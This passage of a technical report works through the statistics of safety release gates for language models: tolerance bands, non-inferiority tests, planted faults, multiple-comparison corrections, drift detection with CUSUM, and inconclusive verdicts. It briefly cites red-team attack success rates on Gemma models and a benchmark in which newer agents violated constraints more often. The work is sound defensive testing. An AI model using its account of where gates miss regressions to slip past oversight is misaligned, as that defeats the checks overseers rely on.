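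Broadwater suggests a larger number, reporting that his estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Across his 90 prompts, that is 1,800 to 4,500 generations, which would measure a mean failure rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. For a single prompt with the same failure rate, 50 generations leave a standard error of 2.0 points, as large as the rate itself (own arithmetic). The error keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of generations, without leveling off at any particular number.

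Miller's rule sets a minimum number of questions, not repetitions. He suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example contains an error, because the variances and covariance he gives make the variance of the difference 1/12, not 1/9, and about 730 questions would be enough (own arithmetic). Both figures are for scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 100%, so a suite in which nearly every response is safe needs its own calculation.

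Instead of using these rules, a team can choose the smallest rise in failure rate it wants to catch, find the total number of generations needed to detect it, and divide by the number of prompts in its suite. For 50 prompts and a rise from 2% to 3%, this gives 61 generations per prompt, although a gate that can stop early when the evidence is clear will often need fewer.

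## The tolerance band and the errors it produces

The accepted model in the running example fails 2% of the time, so 500 generations contain ten unsafe responses on average. One run might contain six and the next fifteen. The tolerance band sets how many failures the gate allows.

### Forms of band

The simplest band is a fixed ceiling, such as blocking any version with a measured failure rate above 4%. A ceiling ignores the baseline, so it also acts as an absolute standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports a preliminary test in which a model failed 5.5% of the time. With 500 generations per run, a 4% ceiling would block a model with that failure rate in about 92% of runs, even if the model had not changed (own arithmetic).

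A team can instead allow a margin above the baseline. With a 2% baseline, a margin of two percentage points gives the same limit as the 4% ceiling, but the limit moves when the team adopts a new baseline. Or the team can run the suite several times on the accepted version, calculate the standard deviation of the failure rates, and block any version whose failure rate is more than two or three standard deviations above the baseline.

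A gate based on a confidence interval can be set to block only if the whole interval lies above the baseline, or to pass only if the whole interval lies below a ceiling. The table shows the number of failures at which each band starts to block. It treats the 2% baseline as exact, uses 95% Wilson intervals, and takes the standard deviation from the binomial formula (own calculations).

| The gate blocks if | 50 generations | 500 generations |
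|---|---|---|
| the measured rate is above 4% | 3 failures | 21 failures |
| the measured rate is more than 2 points above the baseline | 3 | 21 |
| the measured rate is more than 3 standard deviations above the baseline | 4 | 20 |
| the whole interval is above the 2% baseline | 3 | 17 |
| the interval reaches 4% | always blocks | 12 |

A version with 18 failures in 500 generations would pass the top three gates and fail the other two.

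### The operating curve of one gate

An operating curve gives the probability that a gate blocks a version at each possible true failure rate. For the 4% ceiling with 500 generations, the gate blocks at 21 or more failures. If each generation independently fails with probability p, the probability of a block is

1 − Σ C(500, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ

where the sum runs from j = 0 to j = 20. The table compares this gate with one that applies the same ceiling to one generation per prompt (own arithmetic, from exact binomial probabilities or close approximations to them).

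| True failure rate | Blocked with 50 generations | Blocked with 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 7.8% | 0.14% |
| 3% | 19% | 8% |
| 4% | 32% | 44% |
| 5% | 46% | 82% |
| 6% | 58% | 97% |
| 8% | 77% | over 99.9% |

With 500 generations, false alarms are very rare, but a model whose failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4% still passes 56% of the time, and one whose rate has risen to 5% passes 18% of the time. With 50 generations, the gate raises a false alarm in about one run in thirteen and passes a model with a doubled failure rate 68% of the time. The failure rate must reach about 8.4%, more than four times the baseline, before the gate catches the increase 80% of the time.

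Small suites also make the gate very sensitive to how the limit is worded. Two failures in 50 are exactly 4%, so changing the rule from blocking "above 4%" to blocking "at 4% or above" blocks them too, which raises the false alarm rate from 8% to 26%. But a gate that blocks above 5.9% behaves the same as one that blocks above 4%, because no number of failures in 50 gives a rate between the two (own arithmetic). Writing the limit as a number of failures is safer.

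### Narrower bands and more generations

Narrowing the band leads to fewer missed regressions but more false alarms. Adding generations can reduce both errors, as the table shows for two ceilings (own arithmetic).

| Generations | Blocks above | False alarms at 2% | Doubling to 4% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 7.8% | 68% |
| 50 | 3% | 26% | 40% |
| 500 | 4% | 0.14% | 56% |
| 500 | 3% | 4.7% | 15% |
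| 1,500 | 4% | under 0.001% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

With a 4% ceiling, going from 500 to 1,500 generations hardly helps catch a doubling from 2% to 4%, because the true rate is then exactly at the ceiling. Extra generations only help catch regressions that go beyond the band. Likewise, a 3% ceiling misses a rise to 3% about 54% of the time even with 1,500 generations (own arithmetic).

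For a team that can run 500 generations, the choice of ceiling depends mostly on how many false alarms it will accept. If it runs the gate once a week, the 3% ceiling produces two or three false alarms a year and the 4% ceiling produces about one in 14 years (own arithmetic). Most teams could probably handle a few extra investigations in return for missing 15% of doublings instead of 56%.

### When the baseline is also an estimate

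The figures above assume that the accepted model's true failure rate is known to be 2%. In practice the team estimates it from a sample, and ten failures in 500 generations are compatible with a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

Suppose the team stores this result as its baseline and sets its limit two points higher, at 4%. If the true baseline is 3.6%, the gate blocks an unchanged model about 27% of the time. If it is 1.1%, a model whose failure rate has tripled to 3.3% still passes about 84% of the time (own arithmetic). A gate that seems far too strict or too lenient may have a baseline that was, by chance, measured too low or too high.

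Remeasuring both versions for every comparison avoids a lasting bias but introduces two sampling errors each time. With 500 generations per version and a margin of two points, the false alarm rate rises from 0.14% to about 0.9%, while the chance of missing a doubling stays near one half. Using more generations for the stored baseline works better. With 100 failures in 5,000 generations, the confidence interval for its failure rate narrows to 1.6–2.4% (own arithmetic).

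### Bands based on repeated runs

Repeating the baseline run captures some of the variation that binomial formulas leave out, such as changes in server conditions or in the judge. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which studies shortened safety benchmarks, similarly recommends calibrating comparisons of response fingerprints against the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of the same endpoint. Response fingerprints are the patterns of answers that distinguish models with similar average scores.

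A few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. For normally distributed results, the standard deviation from three runs can easily range from one sixth of the true value to almost twice it. With 20 runs, it should usually be within about a third of the true value (own arithmetic).

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with three random seeds per model. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2 (±10.6 points) and 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 (±1.3 points).

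If a team had set its limit at two spreads above Gemma 2's average, the gate would have allowed an attack success rate of up to 40.2%. Gemma 3 would have passed, even though its rate was higher than Gemma 2's in every seed. A band built the same way around Gemma 3 would have allowed a rise of only 2.6 points (own arithmetic). Each seed started a separate search for attacks, so the spreads include variation from the search as well as from the model's answers. Even so, an unstable baseline can widen the band enough to hide a large regression.

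### Two burdens of proof

Teams often compare two versions with a significance test and block the release only if the new version is significantly worse. This puts the burden of proof on the case for blocking, so the release passes when there is little evidence.

In a small suite with 50 generations per version, a gate that uses a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level misses a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% about 98% of the time, and a fivefold rise to 10% about 68% of the time (own arithmetic). A team could make such a gate easier to pass by running fewer generations. Bhardwaj guards against this by also requiring enough statistical power, so a small sample with no significant difference doesn't count as a pass.

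*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose in four families, but the study claims a regression in only two, Grok (up 22.8 points) and GPT (up 14.9 points), where the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. It treats the rise in a smaller Qwen model as merely descriptive at this sample size. A gate that blocked only statistically significant rises would let that model through, although nobody had shown that it was as safe as its predecessor.

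A non-inferiority gate reverses the burden of proof. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. They set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and the new treatment succeeds only if the data rule out a loss that large. In a safety gate, the version passes only if the upper confidence limit for the rise in its failure rate is below the margin.

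Consider an unchanged model with a 2% failure rate and a margin of two points. For a one-sided 95% limit and an 80% chance of passing, the usual sample-size formula gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.02² ≈ 606

generations per version, or 13 for each of 50 prompts. With a margin of one point, the number rises to about 2,400 (own arithmetic).

The significance gate blocks an unchanged model about 5% of the time at every sample size, and the non-inferiority gate passes a model whose failure rate has doubled to 4% about 5% of the time. Each gate's other error depends on the sample size. The next table shows how often the significance gate passes the model with the doubled rate and how often the non-inferiority gate blocks the unchanged model. I calculated these figures with the normal approximation, which is rough for 200 generations.

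| Generations per version | Significance gate misses a doubling | Non-inferiority gate blocks an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68% | 59% |
| 500 | 42% | 27% |
| 900 | 20% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

With too few generations, the significance gate can miss regressions that then affect users, while the non-inferiority gate raises false alarms that the release team has to handle. The non-inferiority gate is better suited to safety because it gives the team, which decides how much to test, a reason to test enough. This holds only if the team can run enough generations, because people will learn to override a gate that blocks most unchanged models.

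Neither rule determines the margin. With a 2% baseline, a margin of two percentage points means the team is prepared to accept almost twice as many unsafe responses.

### Widening a bound with FLEX

Developers of machine-learning software had the same problem before safety gates became common. Their tests often train a small model and check that its error stays below a fixed bound, but the result varies from run to run. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) classified 79 fixes to flaky tests in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*. The most common fix, used in 15 cases, was to adjust the threshold. In one test, a model's accuracy on adversarial images occasionally exceeded the limit of 0.06, so the developers raised it to 0.07.

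The difficulty with such adjustments is knowing how far to go. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, presented a tool that chooses the bound from repeated results. FLEX runs the test at least 100 times and looks at the most extreme values, using a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. Above a high threshold, the tail of many distributions approaches a standard shape, the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that a value above the threshold exceeds it by no more than y is

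1 − (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. When ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve. FLEX fits the curve to the observed extremes and places the bound at a chosen percentile, such as the 99.9th. If the tail is too heavy or the fit fails, it can use the extremes of the observed results instead, or recommend rerunning the test.

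In one example, a test required a statistic to stay below 0.1 but failed 17 times in 500 runs. FLEX estimated from 100 runs that a bound of 0.2 would let the test pass 99.9% of the time. A check with a million samples was consistent with this estimate, and the project's developers accepted the change.

The researchers tried FLEX on 35 flaky tests and proposed fixes for 28. FLEX set new bounds for 19 of these, 17 by fitting the tail of the distribution and two by using observed extremes. It recommended reruns for the other nine. It left the remaining seven tests unchanged because their bounds were already loose enough.

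Of the 19 fixes that the researchers submitted, developers had accepted nine and rejected six by the time of publication. The main danger of FLEX is that it assumes the current code is correct, so it can treat a bug's effects as normal variation. This happened with one of the rejected fixes. A test in Microsoft's Hummingbird library allowed a difference of 0.00001 between two sets of predictions, and FLEX proposed raising the bound to about 3.27. The developers looked into the large differences and found a bug.

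A safety team would make the same mistake if it widened the band until the accepted model passed, without reading the responses that caused the blocks. The team doesn't need FLEX's curve to allow for sampling error, because the binomial distribution describes independent failures. If the team allows up to 21 failures in 500 generations, a model with a 2% failure rate will pass 99.9% of the time. A model with twice that failure rate will pass about 65% of the time (own arithmetic). Setting the limit at a percentile of the baseline controls only false alarms, so the team can't use that percentile to determine which regressions will get through.

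### Tightening a bound with FASER

*FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) added the missing error, in which a test passes on faulty code. Their tool plants small faults in the code and measures how often the test catches them. Programmers call a deliberately faulty copy a mutant and say that a test "kills" a mutant when the test fails on it.

FASER first runs the original test 100 times to estimate how often it would pass under each possible bound. It then makes mutants of the code, for example by changing a minus sign to a plus or replacing one library function with a similar one, and runs the test 100 times on each. FASER keeps only mutants whose results differ from the original's in a statistical test, because no bound could separate the others from the correct code.

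For a given bound θ, the mutation score is the average probability that the test kills a mutant. FASER looks for the bound that maximizes

α × (probability that the original passes) + (1 − α) × (mutation score)

while keeping the estimated probability of a pass above a minimum, which the researchers set at 99%. The weight α expresses how much the developer values a stable test compared with a sensitive one.

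One test of an attack on image classifiers allowed a result of up to 0.5, although the correct code never produced more than 0.24 in 100 runs. The tool FASER lowered the bound to 0.29, which raised the mutation score, the share of planted faults the test caught, from 76.7% to 87.8%. A bound of 0.18 would have caught 95% of the faults, but FASER estimated that correct code would then pass only 84% of the time.

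FASER found that 23 of 87 tests had bounds that were too loose. Tightening them raised the average mutation score from 36.35% to 52.11%, so the improved tests still missed nearly half of the planted faults. The tighter bounds rarely caused failures. When the researchers ran ten of the tests 10,000 times each, the average pass rate was 99.88%. Developers had accepted 14 of the 19 proposed changes and rejected none.

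Xia and colleagues criticize FLEX for producing very conservative bounds and ignoring their effect on fault detection. But the two studies' results differ partly because FLEX started with tests that had already failed at random, while FASER excluded such tests. Neither study shows that bounds in general are too tight or too loose.

The same approach works for the safety gate. With 500 generations and a 2% baseline, the strictest limit that lets the accepted model pass at least 99% of the time is 18 failures, or 3.6%. Lowering the limit from 4% to 3.6% raises false alarms from 0.14% to 0.7%, but cuts the chance of missing a doubled failure rate from 56% to about 38% (own arithmetic). FASER needs mutants to estimate fault detection because a bug's effect on the results isn't known in advance. For the gate, the binomial formula gives the chance of detecting any assumed rise in the failure rate,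 but it can't predict whether a particular change to the system will cause such a rise on the team's prompts.

### Planting faults in a language-model system

A safety team could find out by deliberately weakening copies of its accepted system. The easiest way is to delete the system prompt's instruction to refuse dangerous requests. Bhardwaj's planted changes for AI agents include this kind of deletion, reordered instructions, irrelevant text in the prompt, a misleading tool description, and an older or weaker model.

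Fine-tuning is another realistic source of faults. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that further training on just 100 harmless examples erased most of the gains a model had made on two external benchmarks through safety training. A team might cause this loss by accident while adapting a model to its product, so its gate ought to catch it.

Before using a weakened copy, the team would have to check that it is less safe. It could run far more generations than the gate normally uses, ideally on a wider set of prompts. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), which plants faults in the internal structure of models, describes such a check. The researchers train a clean and a faulty model with each of five seeds and test whether the differences go in the expected direction. With five pairs and a 5% significance level, a fault can pass their check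 only if the difference goes in the expected direction in every pair (own arithmetic).

The team would then run the normal gate many times on each copy and record how often it blocks. Suppose three copies have true failure rates of 3%, 5% and 8% on the suite. With 500 generations and a 4% ceiling, the gate blocks them 8%, 82% and nearly 100% of the time, for an average, or mutation score, of 63%. This average doesn't show that the gate nearly always misses the mildest fault. Lowering the ceiling to 3.6% raises the score to about 70% (own arithmetic).

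If a copy is less safe on the wider set of prompts but not on the gate's own suite, the team needs new prompts, because tightening the band would only add false alarms. An operating curve can't show this problem because it is based on the failure rate on the suite.

The team should also run the gate on an unmodified copy, because a flaky gate will block some copies by chance, whether or not they contain planted faults. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if the verdict changes, if the scores differ significantly and by more than a minimum amount, or if the distribution of outputs shifts. For setting a tolerance band, a mutant should count as caught only if the gate blocks it, because a shift in outputs that doesn't stop the release is still a missed regression.

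Planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. Bhardwaj's theorem links a high mutation score to detecting real regressions, but it assumes that complex faults are combinations of simple ones that the planted changes represent. That is a strong assumption for a language model, because a new training run can change behaviour in ways that no prompt edit imitates. A team could at least choose faults that match its main worries. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for ordinary code. It plants relatively few faults, all related to one concern such as privacy and all missed by the existing tests, and then writes tests to catch them.

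No team seems to have published a case of using planted faults to set the tolerance band of a safety gate. In the closest work, *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues altered one component of a system at a time, including the system prompt, and found that each of their rule-based settings either passed some altered systems or failed the original. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the word "mutation", but for changes to the test prompts, which turned 97 prompts into 1,836 variants. Those changes can reveal requests that get around a model's refusals, but they don't measure whether a gate would detect a worse model.

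Without planted faults, teams have to judge a gate by what happens after release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, no version that passed the gate later had to be rolled back. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 20 versions had passed, seeing no rollbacks would be compatible with a rollback rate of up to 14% (own arithmetic). A modest rise in unsafe answers may also go unnoticed and so never lead to a rollback.

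## Real regressions that stay inside the band

A gate can work as designed and still pass a model that has become worse. Xia and colleagues examined an image-classifier test and found that a tighter limit caught more of the planted faults. Tightening the band on a safety gate helps less, because a single failure rate for the whole suite doesn't show which prompts failed or how dangerous the responses were.

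### One prompt that starts failing every time

Suppose one of the 50 prompts never failed on the accepted version but fails every time on the new one. With ten generations per prompt, it adds ten unsafe responses to the roughly ten from the other 49 prompts. The pooled failure rate across all 500 generations rises from about 2% to about 4%. A gate with a 4% ceiling blocks a version only at 21 or more failures, so it passes this one about 58% of the time (own arithmetic).

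The regression is obvious in the results for that prompt, which went from no failures in ten generations to ten in ten. Extra generations hardly help the pooled gate detect it, as with any rise that stops at the ceiling. A larger suite makes the problem worse, because the same change among 500 prompts would add only 0.2 percentage points to the pooled rate.

The team can add a limit for each category of prompt. Suppose the suite has five categories of ten prompts, and the failure rate in one category rises from 2% to 10%. The pooled rate rises to only 3.6%, and the gate passes the new version about 74% of the time. If the gate also blocks a release when any category has seven or more failures in its 100 generations, the category limit catches the rise 88% of the time. On an unchanged model, the five category limits together raise a false alarm in 2% of runs (own arithmetic).

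Per-prompt limits are more sensitive to concentrated failures, but there are ten times as many. The table compares two such limits with the pooled gate. The false alarm column assumes that every prompt normally fails 2% of the time. For the per-prompt limits, the last three columns count only blocks caused by the prompt that got worse (own arithmetic).

| The gate blocks if | False alarms | One prompt rises to 20% | To 50% | To 100% |
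|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 20 of 500 responses are unsafe | 0.14% | 1% | 6% | 42% |
| any prompt fails at least twice in ten | 56% | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| any prompt fails at least three times in ten | 4.2% | 32% | 95% | 100% |

### The cost of many separate limits

If a gate runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With ten generations per prompt, no limit on failures gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Blocking a release at two failures gives a rate of 1.6% per prompt, which still produces the 56% chance of at least one false alarm shown in the table.

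The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each of the 50 tests gets 0.1%. A threshold of three failures in ten runs meets that standard, since an unchanged prompt reaches it only 0.09% of the time. The correction also reduces power, lowering the chance of catching a prompt whose failure rate has risen to 20% from 62% to 32%.

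The Holm correction recovers some of this power. Each test's p-value is here the probability that an unchanged category would fail at least as often as this one did. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests and an overall rate of 5%, it compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

Suppose the five categories have 7, 7, 6, 2 and 1 failures in 100 generations each. Their p-values are about 0.4%, 0.4%, 1.5%, 60% and 87%, and Holm's thresholds are 1%, 1.25%, 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%. Holm flags the first three categories and stops at the fourth. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 1%, so it flags only the first two (own arithmetic).

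However, Holm and Bonferroni always agree on whether to block a release, because both flag something only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/m. Holm can still give the team a longer list of prompts to repair. Both corrections keep the overall false alarm rate below 5% even when the tests are correlated, as they would be for several variants of one jailbreak.

Both also need an accurate baseline for every prompt. If ten prompts normally fail 10% of the time and the other 40 never fail, the average is still 2%, but the limit of three failures in ten blocks an unchanged model in about 52% of runs (own arithmetic). Ten generations per prompt are far too few to identify the prompts that need a higher limit. A team could combine stored results from ten accepted releases to get 100 generations per prompt, provided the failure rate had stayed the same across those releases.

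### Six small steps from 2% to 11%

The failure rate may well have changed even when a release stays inside the band. Suppose a gate compares each release only with the one before and allows a rise of two percentage points. If every release is 1.5 points worse than the last, the true failure rate rises from 2% to 11% over six releases, although no single rise exceeds the band.

With 500 generations per release, all six releases pass on the first attempt only about 11% of the time, because sampling error usually pushes at least one measurement over the limit. With 5,000 generations, they all pass about 60% of the time (own arithmetic, treating the previous release's rate as known). A more precise gate is therefore more likely to let through a rise that its band allows.

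Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. If a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next one, the losses can add up. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40% less effective than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern that this could happen with coronary stents and heart valves if researchers test each generation only against the previous one, as a software team tests each release against the last.

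Anything that makes the two groups in a non-inferiority trial look more alike increases the risk of accepting an inferior drug. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, that risk can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A safety gate would have a similar weakness if a routing error sent some of the new version's test prompts to the old model.

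### How often biocreep happens

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, starting with one against a placebo. Each later drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. Biocreep was rare when a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial and the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the standard. A useless or nearly useless drug was approved in 0 to 6% of the series, depending on the quality of the new drugs. The standard's effectiveness tended to move up and down instead of declining steadily.

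Biocreep became common in less favourable settings. In one, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell with each trial. No series in that setting led to the approval of an ineffective drug if the new drugs came from a fixed range of quality. But 23% of series did if the new drugs were on average slightly worse than the standard at the time, and 44% did if the analysis also ignored uncertainty about the standard's effect.

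Drift in a safety gate would likewise require changes that consistently move the failure rate in one direction. If releases are as likely to improve as to get worse, the failure rate should tend to fall, because the gate blocks some of the large increases and none of the large decreases. But a team that keeps training its model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or keeps moving to cheaper models, could make each release slightly less safe than the last.

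The margin offers limited protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated which treatments would pass. If 69% of the new treatments were worse than the standard, an average of 52% of the accepted ones would also be worse. Because the 69% is an assumption, the simulation measures how well the margins filter out worse treatments, not how many of them patients receive.

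Evidence from actual approvals is more reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *New Drug Approval* (2010) identified 18 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials. FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies* (2010) summarized the result as no evidence of biocreep. Officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the same comparison drug unless the newer one had proved superior, which would prevent the series of comparisons against slightly worse drugs that biocreep depends on.

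Software may be more exposed than drugs because updates are quick and easy. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Jean Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated updates to a diagnostic model with a margin of five points on each of two accuracy measures. Each update made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When the approval policy compared each update only with the last approved version, the model ended up significantly worse on both.

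### Anchors and ceilings

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed version, called an anchor. With an anchor at 2% and a two-point band, the gate would probably pass the drifting model in the example at 3.5%, but it would block the next release, at 5%, about 82% of the time.

A fixed anchor stops being useful once the model improves. If the team reduces the failure rate to 0.5%, a limit based on the old 2% version still allows later releases to reach 4%, eight times the rate users are used to. Jean Feng and colleagues simulated a series of updates that first improved the model and then alternated between making it worse and better. A policy that compared every update with the original model performed about as badly as approving everything.

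They recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. This stricter policy prevented the steady decline in their first simulation. But in the simulation with alternating updates, comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance, because it approved good updates more readily.

For a safety gate, a team could use its best approved version as the anchor and replace it only when a newer one is clearly safer. The version with the lowest measured failure rate may just have been lucky. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 2% and each is measured on 500 generations, the lowest of the ten measured rates averages about 1.1% (own arithmetic). The team should therefore remeasure a version before making it the anchor.

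Even a good anchor depends on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the statistical guarantees of policies like Feng's hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A fixed suite meets this condition for the prompts it contains, but attackers keep inventing new ones. When the team adds prompts, it also has to run them on the anchor, which it can't do if the provider has withdrawn that version.

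An absolute ceiling on the failure rate doesn't require comparison with an earlier version. Drug researchers can rarely use an equivalent limit, because giving patients a placebo is often unethical once an effective treatment exists. They have to infer a new drug's effect from a chain of earlier trials. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, therefore recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data. A release team can measure every version's failure rate directly on the same prompts, so it can always check whether the rate exceeds the ceiling.

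### Adding up small rises

A ceiling detects drift only after the failure rate has come close to it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can give an earlier warning by adding up small excesses over several releases. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for industrial quality control. The formula is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the number of failures for release t, k is a reference value slightly above the normal number, and S starts at zero. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit h. Because S can't fall below zero, a run of good releases doesn't build up credit that could hide a later rise.

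In the running example, the accepted model averages ten failures in 500 generations. The table shows invented results for seven releases, using k = 12 and h = 10.

| Release | Failures | Measured rate | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.2% | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.8% | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.0% | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 2.8% | 7 |
| 7 | 16 | 3.2% | 11 |

No release has a failure rate that reaches the 4% ceiling or exceeds its predecessor's by a full percentage point, but the chart signals at release 7. The chart was last at zero at release 3, which suggests the rise began around then.

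With these settings, an unchanged model would trigger a false alarm about once in 250 releases. If the true failure rate rose to 3% and stayed there, the chart would signal after four or five releases on average, while the 4% ceiling would take about a dozen releases to block one (own arithmetic). Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the warning. The chart needs the same number of generations and the same judge for every release. Bhardwaj notes that agentrial, a testing framework for AI agents, already includes CUSUM drift detection.

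### When failures become more serious

None of these checks would detect a change in how harmful the failures are. Suppose nine of the accepted version's ten failures are typically mild, such as vague tips on shoplifting, and one is grave, such as usable instructions for a weapon. A new version averages five of each. The pooled failure rate is still 2%, and the gate passes it 99.9% of the time.

One answer is to weight failures by severity. If a grave failure counts ten times as much as a mild one, the average score rises from 19 to 55 in the new version. But the weights make the score noisier, because a few rare failures dominate it. A gate that blocks scores above 50 stops the new version about 56% of the time and an unchanged one 0.8% of the time. A separate limit that blocks at five or more grave failures stops the new version just as often, with half as many false alarms (own arithmetic).

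The separate limit also keeps a release from making up for an additional grave failure by removing ten mild ones, which a weight of ten would allow. Jean Feng and colleagues give each accuracy measure its own margin, so that a gain on one can't offset an excessive loss on another. A safety team could likewise set a separate margin for each level of severity.

Some failures may seem too dangerous to tolerate at any rate. A team could list five prompts, perhaps requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, and block the release if the model gives an unsafe response to any of them, but this makes the gate flaky again. If the model fails on each prompt once in 1,000 generations on average, running each prompt ten times will block an unchanged model 4.9% of the time. Running each 100 times raises that to 39% (own arithmetic), because every extra generation is another chance to trigger the block.

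The team could have the gate send a listed prompt 50 more times after it fails, and block the release only if it fails again. The table shows how often each rule would block a release because of one listed prompt, as calculated for this report.

| True failure rate of the prompt | Any failure in 10 generations | Confirmed by another failure in 50 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
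| 5% | 40% | 37% |
| 20% | 89% | 89% |

Confirmation cuts the false alarm rate across the five prompts from 4.9% to about 0.2% and hardly affects the detection of large regressions, but it misses most smaller ones. A prompt whose failure rate has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, passes 96% of the time. Using 100 generations for the first check and 100 for confirmation catches that increase 40% of the time, but raises the false alarm rate across the five prompts to 4.4%.

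A rule that requires a failure to be confirmed is no longer zero tolerance. If the prompt fails once in the first ten generations and never in the next 50, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 8.9% (own arithmetic, from a 95% Wilson interval). If the failing response really was dangerous, it is still dangerous after 50 refusals.

A person should therefore read the response first, which can rule out a judge error without hiding a real failure. If the response is dangerous, the team can send the same prompt to the accepted version the same number of times. If that version fails too, both versions need repair, because blocking the new release leaves users with a model that has the same problem.

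A short list also makes a much larger first check affordable. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 generations per prompt without a failure, or 15,000 for five prompts. By my calculation, that would cost about $1.27 at the prices Broadwater used for judged one-turn responses.

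## Stopping early and allowing an inconclusive verdict

The gates described so far run a fixed number of generations and then either pass or block the version. With little evidence, that verdict is close to a guess. Suppose a gate with a 4% ceiling runs 50 generations. It passes a version with one failure and blocks a version with three, but the 95% Wilson intervals for their failure rates are 0.4–10.5% and 2.1–16.2% (own arithmetic), so either version's true rate could be above or below the ceiling.

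A gate can return a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there is too little evidence to pass or fail the model. It can also stop early once the results are clear, instead of always running a fixed number of generations.

### Three verdicts

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for testing AI agents, gives one of three verdicts by comparing a confidence interval for the agent's pass rate with a threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

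In his example, an agent succeeds in 90% of trials and must meet a threshold of 85%. The table shows recomputed 95% Wilson intervals, which differ slightly from his.

| Trials | Successes | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6–95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6–94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | pass |

The agent barely passes at 200 trials. With one more failure, the lower limit would be 84.5% and the verdict would still be inconclusive (own arithmetic).

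The rule is reversed for a safety gate, because a low failure rate is good. With a 4% ceiling and 500 generations, a version passes with up to 11 failures, fails with 29 or more, and is inconclusive in between. With only 50 generations it cannot pass, because even zero failures leaves an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate (own arithmetic).

### What to do with an inconclusive result

Inconclusive results are common near the ceiling. With 500 generations, the accepted model in the running example, which fails 2% of the time, gets an inconclusive result in about 30% of runs. A model that fails 5% of the time gets an inconclusive result in about 77% of runs and a fail verdict in only 23% (own arithmetic).

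The release pipeline still has to either release or block these versions. If it releases them, the model with a 5% failure rate reaches users about three times out of four. If it blocks them, the team has to deal with a false alarm in 30% of runs on an unchanged model.

Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person. His software exits with code 0 for a pass, 1 for a fail and 2 for an inconclusive result. Build systems normally treat any nonzero code as a failure, but a team can configure code 2 as a warning. An inconclusive result then has the same effect as a pass unless someone acts on the warning.

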